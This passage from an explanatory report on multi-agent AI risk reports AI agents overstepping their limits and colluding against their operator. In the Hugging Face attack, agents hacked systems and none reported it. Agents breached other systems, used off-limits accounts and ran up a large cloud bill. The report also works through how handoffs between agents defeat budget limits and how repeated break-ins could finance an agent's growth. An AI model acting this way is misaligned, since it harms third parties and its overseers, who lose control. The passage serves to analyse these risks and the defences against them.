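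The agents mostly wanted a passing score on the test, which OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible for many of them. They attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the scoring worked. Wijk and colleagues think that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This was partly because some agents ran experiments that risked their own chance of passing but gave the others information. One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. But the agents also duplicated work, and there was some open conflict between them.

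This is the clearest observed case of agents pooling their efforts against their operator's wishes. It is direct evidence against assuming that agents will stay separate because someone has told them to or tried to keep them apart. But all the agents belonged to one company and faced similar tasks with the same scoring. It is still unknown whether agents with different owners, such as a bakery and a bank, would join in an attack that neither owner wanted.

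The agents also behaved very similarly. Of the 533 that were active on their message board during the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), investigators found that only a handful of agents considered alerting OpenAI and none alerted it. If 1,200 agents had each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting the others, the chance that none would do so would have been about one in 170,000 (0.99^1,200), so either each agent was extremely unlikely to report or their decisions were closely linked.

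The agents' choices may have been linked in at least two ways. Many of the agents were copies of the same models and could have inherited the same attitudes from training. They were also reading one another's messages, and some justified taking part by pointing out that their peers were doing it. We can't tell these explanations apart in this incident, so it is weaker evidence for the more worrying idea that thousands of copies with no contact would make the same harmful choice when they met the same opportunity.

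However, agents may not need to exchange messages to collude. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learnt to keep prices above the competitive level just by observing the market. A complicated attack would probably need more explicit planning than keeping prices high, which is a simple goal that each seller can pursue by watching the others.

### Handing on the work

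The agents in the OpenAI incident had limited computing budgets, but they could get past the limits by sharing what they learnt. Axios reports that as the budget of the agent that created the message board ran down, it passed its accumulated work to a fresh agent with more resources. Although the first agent could not give away its remaining computing power, it could easily copy its knowledge.

How much this weakens a budget limit depends on how much work each handover loses. In AISI's tests on the simulated network The Last Ones, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. Suppose each agent may use only 10 million. If nothing is lost, three agents working one after another reach the threshold. More generally, if each agent can use *B* tokens and a fraction *q* of the useful work disappears at every handover, a chain of *k* agents accomplishes as much as one agent with

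*B* × (1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*) / *q* tokens.

If a fifth of the work is lost at each handoff, five agents do as much as one agent with about 34 million tokens, so they cross the threshold. If half is lost, the total stays below 20 million, however many agents take part. A limit on each agent's budget can therefore stop a long chain of agents if they lose enough work at each handoff. That protection would disappear if agents wrote better notes for their successors, even if nobody raised the limit.

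The formula describes agents that work in sequence. Agents that divide a problem into separate parts, as the mathematical agents could, may lose much less.

### Buying and stealing computing power

An agent can also increase its share of computing power by spending money its operator never meant it to spend. In May 2026, an agent assigned to scan a hobbyists' computer network rented five large servers from Amazon's cloud service and ran up a bill of $6,531 in 24 hours. According to *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026), a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894, and the operator asked the hobbyists for donations to pay it.

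The agent was apparently trying to do its job and had no plan to accumulate power. But in one day it spent at least 650 times the monthly cost of a suitable server. Its share of computing power therefore depended on how much credit the cloud company would give the agent's operator, and hardly at all on what the task required.

Agents have also used accounts that were off limits. *RSIGym* (2026) describes experiments in which agents do AI research with a fixed budget. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, used an account intended for its own running costs to consult roughly 14 other models. A second AI monitoring the experiment warned the researchers, who stopped the agent after 15 successful requests that cost about 6 cents in total. The case shows that a budget limits an agent only if it covers every account the agent can reach.

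AI agents have already stolen access to computer systems, too. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents also got into an environment belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account on another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

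These agents obtained access they should not have had, but the published accounts don't describe any of them building up a lasting store of money or computing power. That further step is still conjecture, though it could become feasible if break-ins earned more than they cost. In the campaign that Reuters reported, a successful break-in cost about 50 dollars in tokens. If an agent started with 2,000 dollars, gained 60 dollars from each break-in and reinvested everything, its budget would grow by 20 per cent a round and pass 10 million dollars after 47 rounds.

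But at a profit of 10 dollars each, the agent would need about a million successful break-ins, any of which victims, cloud companies or the police might notice. If each brought in 1,000 dollars, it would need only about 10,500. The risk that an agent could finance its own growth therefore depends less on the cost of breaking in than on how much it can take each time before the victim's bank or cloud provider shuts it out. Stolen computing power is also hard to keep, because the rightful owner can switch it off.

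### Giving an agent only what it needs

Operators can make it harder for agents to gain resources by giving each agent only the access its task requires, a principle called *least privilege*. The bakery's agent might be allowed to order up to $2,000 of flour a month from two suppliers and do nothing else with their systems. In the market that Tomašev and colleagues propose, each agent would register a role, such as data analyst, and could take only the actions and see only the information that fit that role.

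Least privilege caps the damage an agent can do with the access its operator gives it. A $10 spending limit would have prevented the $6,531 bill. This kind of limit works regardless of the agent's reasoning or intentions, even if nobody notices that the agent has gone wrong.

But the limits have to exist in the systems the agent uses. *AI Safety* (2026) lists excessive or poorly defined access among the causes of recent incidents. In one, an agent trying to move its user up a gym's waiting list cancelled another customer's reservation. The agent could use functions that ordinary customers never saw, and the gym's system did not check whose reservation it was cancelling. The user may well have believed the agent could do only what a customer could.

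An agent may also use its legitimate access for the wrong person, which *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) calls "resource hijacking". Suppose a software project lets an agent use its chips to test code. An outsider might persuade the agent to train the outsider's own model on those chips. This would increase the outsider's effective share of computing power, even though the agent never revealed a password or handed over the chips. A check only on whether the agent was entitled to use the chips would not detect the misuse.

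Least privilege is weakest against the patchwork problem. Even if agents B, C and D in the financial example each had only the minimum access for their task, together they could still do the forbidden analysis. Stricter division of access also gives agents more reason to work together, because each lacks more of what it needs.

An agent that has to ask a person for every new permission is slower and less useful than one with broad access, so businesses in a hurry will be tempted to grant more access than necessary. The protection that comes from limiting access therefore depends in practice on habits and incentives as well as on the quality of the software.

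### Markets with walls

A second approach restricts dealings between agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose *insulated markets* in which agents can trade services with one another but can't directly reach the open internet, the real financial system or critical infrastructure. Everything entering or leaving would pass through a monitored gateway, and people would approve payments and other consequential actions.

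Inside the market, further barriers would separate different kinds of work. An agent that runs code would have to send any request to an agent with access to data through a slow, monitored channel. This addresses the weakness of rules that apply to one agent at a time. In the financial example, C's figures would have to pass through a gateway before D could analyse them, and the gateway could block them.

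Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in using many limited agents instead of one powerful AI, because overseers can record, slow down or block messages between agents but can't easily govern one AI's internal reasoning. This advantage doesn't depend on how much power each agent has. But it exists only if the agents have no other way to communicate, and OpenAI's agents found one through a service they shared.

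Insulating a market limits what its agents can do to the outside world, but also makes them less useful. A completely sealed market would be safe but nearly worthless. Tomašev and colleagues call this trade-off the leakage problem: agents are valuable because they affect the real world, but each channel that lets them do so is also a possible route for harm.

Human approval is hard to scale. If 10,000 agents each requested approval for ten consequential actions a day, and each reviewer could judge one a minute for eight hours, the market would need about 208 reviewers. A million agents would need almost 21,000. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a very capable system might also overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers, so human approval may not be enough even where it is necessary.

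Several proposed measures would directly target the share of computing power and agents that one operator or group controls. The market would tie each agent, including those created by other agents, to its owner's verified legal identity, so that an overseer could add up everything one operator controls. If a group began to monopolise computing power or create new agents unusually fast, the market could isolate it and impose a quota. The exact conditions for stepping in would have to be secret and change over time, because groups that knew them could stay just below the limit.

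Agents might also have to deposit money before taking on risky work, which they would lose if they caused harm. This could restrain an agent that wants to keep trading, but it would hardly deter one trying to destroy as much as it could.

These proposals would not limit what agents do outside the market. Someone running an open-weights model on private machines would not have to join unless other people refused to deal with unregistered agents. Most of the proposals are also untried, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many still need development.

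To keep every agent's share of power small, these proposals need somebody who can identify, restrict and shut down all of the agents. Whoever can do that holds more power than any single agent would. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a powerful group of people, or the patchwork AGI itself, might take over these controls and disable them or turn them into a weapon.

### Staging access to dangerous abilities

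Developers can also control which agents get a dangerous ability, and when. Tomašev and colleagues propose letting agents request actions in high-stakes fields only if they hold a security certificate. In an example of *staged access*, Project Glasswing gave a group of large organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defence.

Staged access limits the number of possible attackers for a time, and choosing carefully who gets access may make misuse even less likely. It does not reduce the harm that those with access can do, and they may use that access on behalf of others, as the agent with the borrowed chips did. Its protection also ends when somebody publishes a comparable model. Going by AISI's estimate of how far open models lag in hacking, a developer acting alone can probably delay wider access by months, not years.

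The developer of an open model can't stage access in this way, because everyone who downloads the weights gets the same abilities. It can try to remove a dangerous ability before release, as the Chinese company Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 by removing material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's in-house test of how well models exploit real software flaws.

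| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the released model's failure rate, to 19 per cent of the tasks, compared with the version that had the full training. But the released model still scored about 48 percentage points higher than its predecessor, and without the cuts the gain would have been about 57. Removing the material therefore prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. This is probably because much of the skill needed to attack software is also needed to write and repair it, and Moonshot had made the model much better at programming.

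An attacker who wanted the best open model on this test could use DeepSeek's, so Moonshot's cuts may not have raised the threshold cost of an attack. If every developer of open models made similar cuts, the best open model available to attackers would be somewhat weaker. People could still try to restore the missing ability with further training, and we can't tell from Moonshot's scores how much that would cost.

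In July, the British and American government institutes that test AI found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the most recent models with strong hacking ability (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). By October, a deliberately weakened successor solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 on Moonshot's test. Any protection that came from open models being less capable was therefore disappearing much faster than such cuts in ability could restore it.

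### Controlling materials that nobody can copy

The fourth kind of limit applies to physical inputs. A laboratory that wants a particular stretch of DNA usually buys it from a company that makes DNA to order. The company can check whether the sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. Bengio and colleagues noted that there is little evidence about how well these checks would work against threats that involve AI.

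A *chokepoint* of this kind has an advantage over limits on individual agents because it applies equally to groups. Ten thousand agents can share knowledge and pool their money, but if their project needs a controlled material, they still have to obtain it, just as a single agent would. Cheaper AI doesn't remove this obstacle either, just as the physical part of a threshold cost can stay high while the rest falls.

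Chokepoints work best when there are few suppliers and all of them take part. If 19 out of 20 companies screened their orders, a buyer they turned away could still try the twentieth, so the screening might stop fewer than 95 per cent of dangerous purchases. The least careful supplier largely determines how hard the material is to obtain. A voluntary system can therefore protect people much less than its coverage suggests, and requiring the remaining suppliers to screen may achieve more than stricter checks at those that already do.

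The supplier also has to know who will ultimately use the material, because an agent can order through a business, and a reputable laboratory may do work for a client it barely knows. Least privilege is hard to enforce for the same reason when an agent uses its operator's chips for somebody else. But a company that ships a physical product has more time to ask questions than a computer that responds to requests in a fraction of a second.

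Screening DNA orders hinders only attacks that need DNA from a supplier. It does not protect against harm that agents can do entirely with software, such as the attack on Hugging Face by 700 agents.
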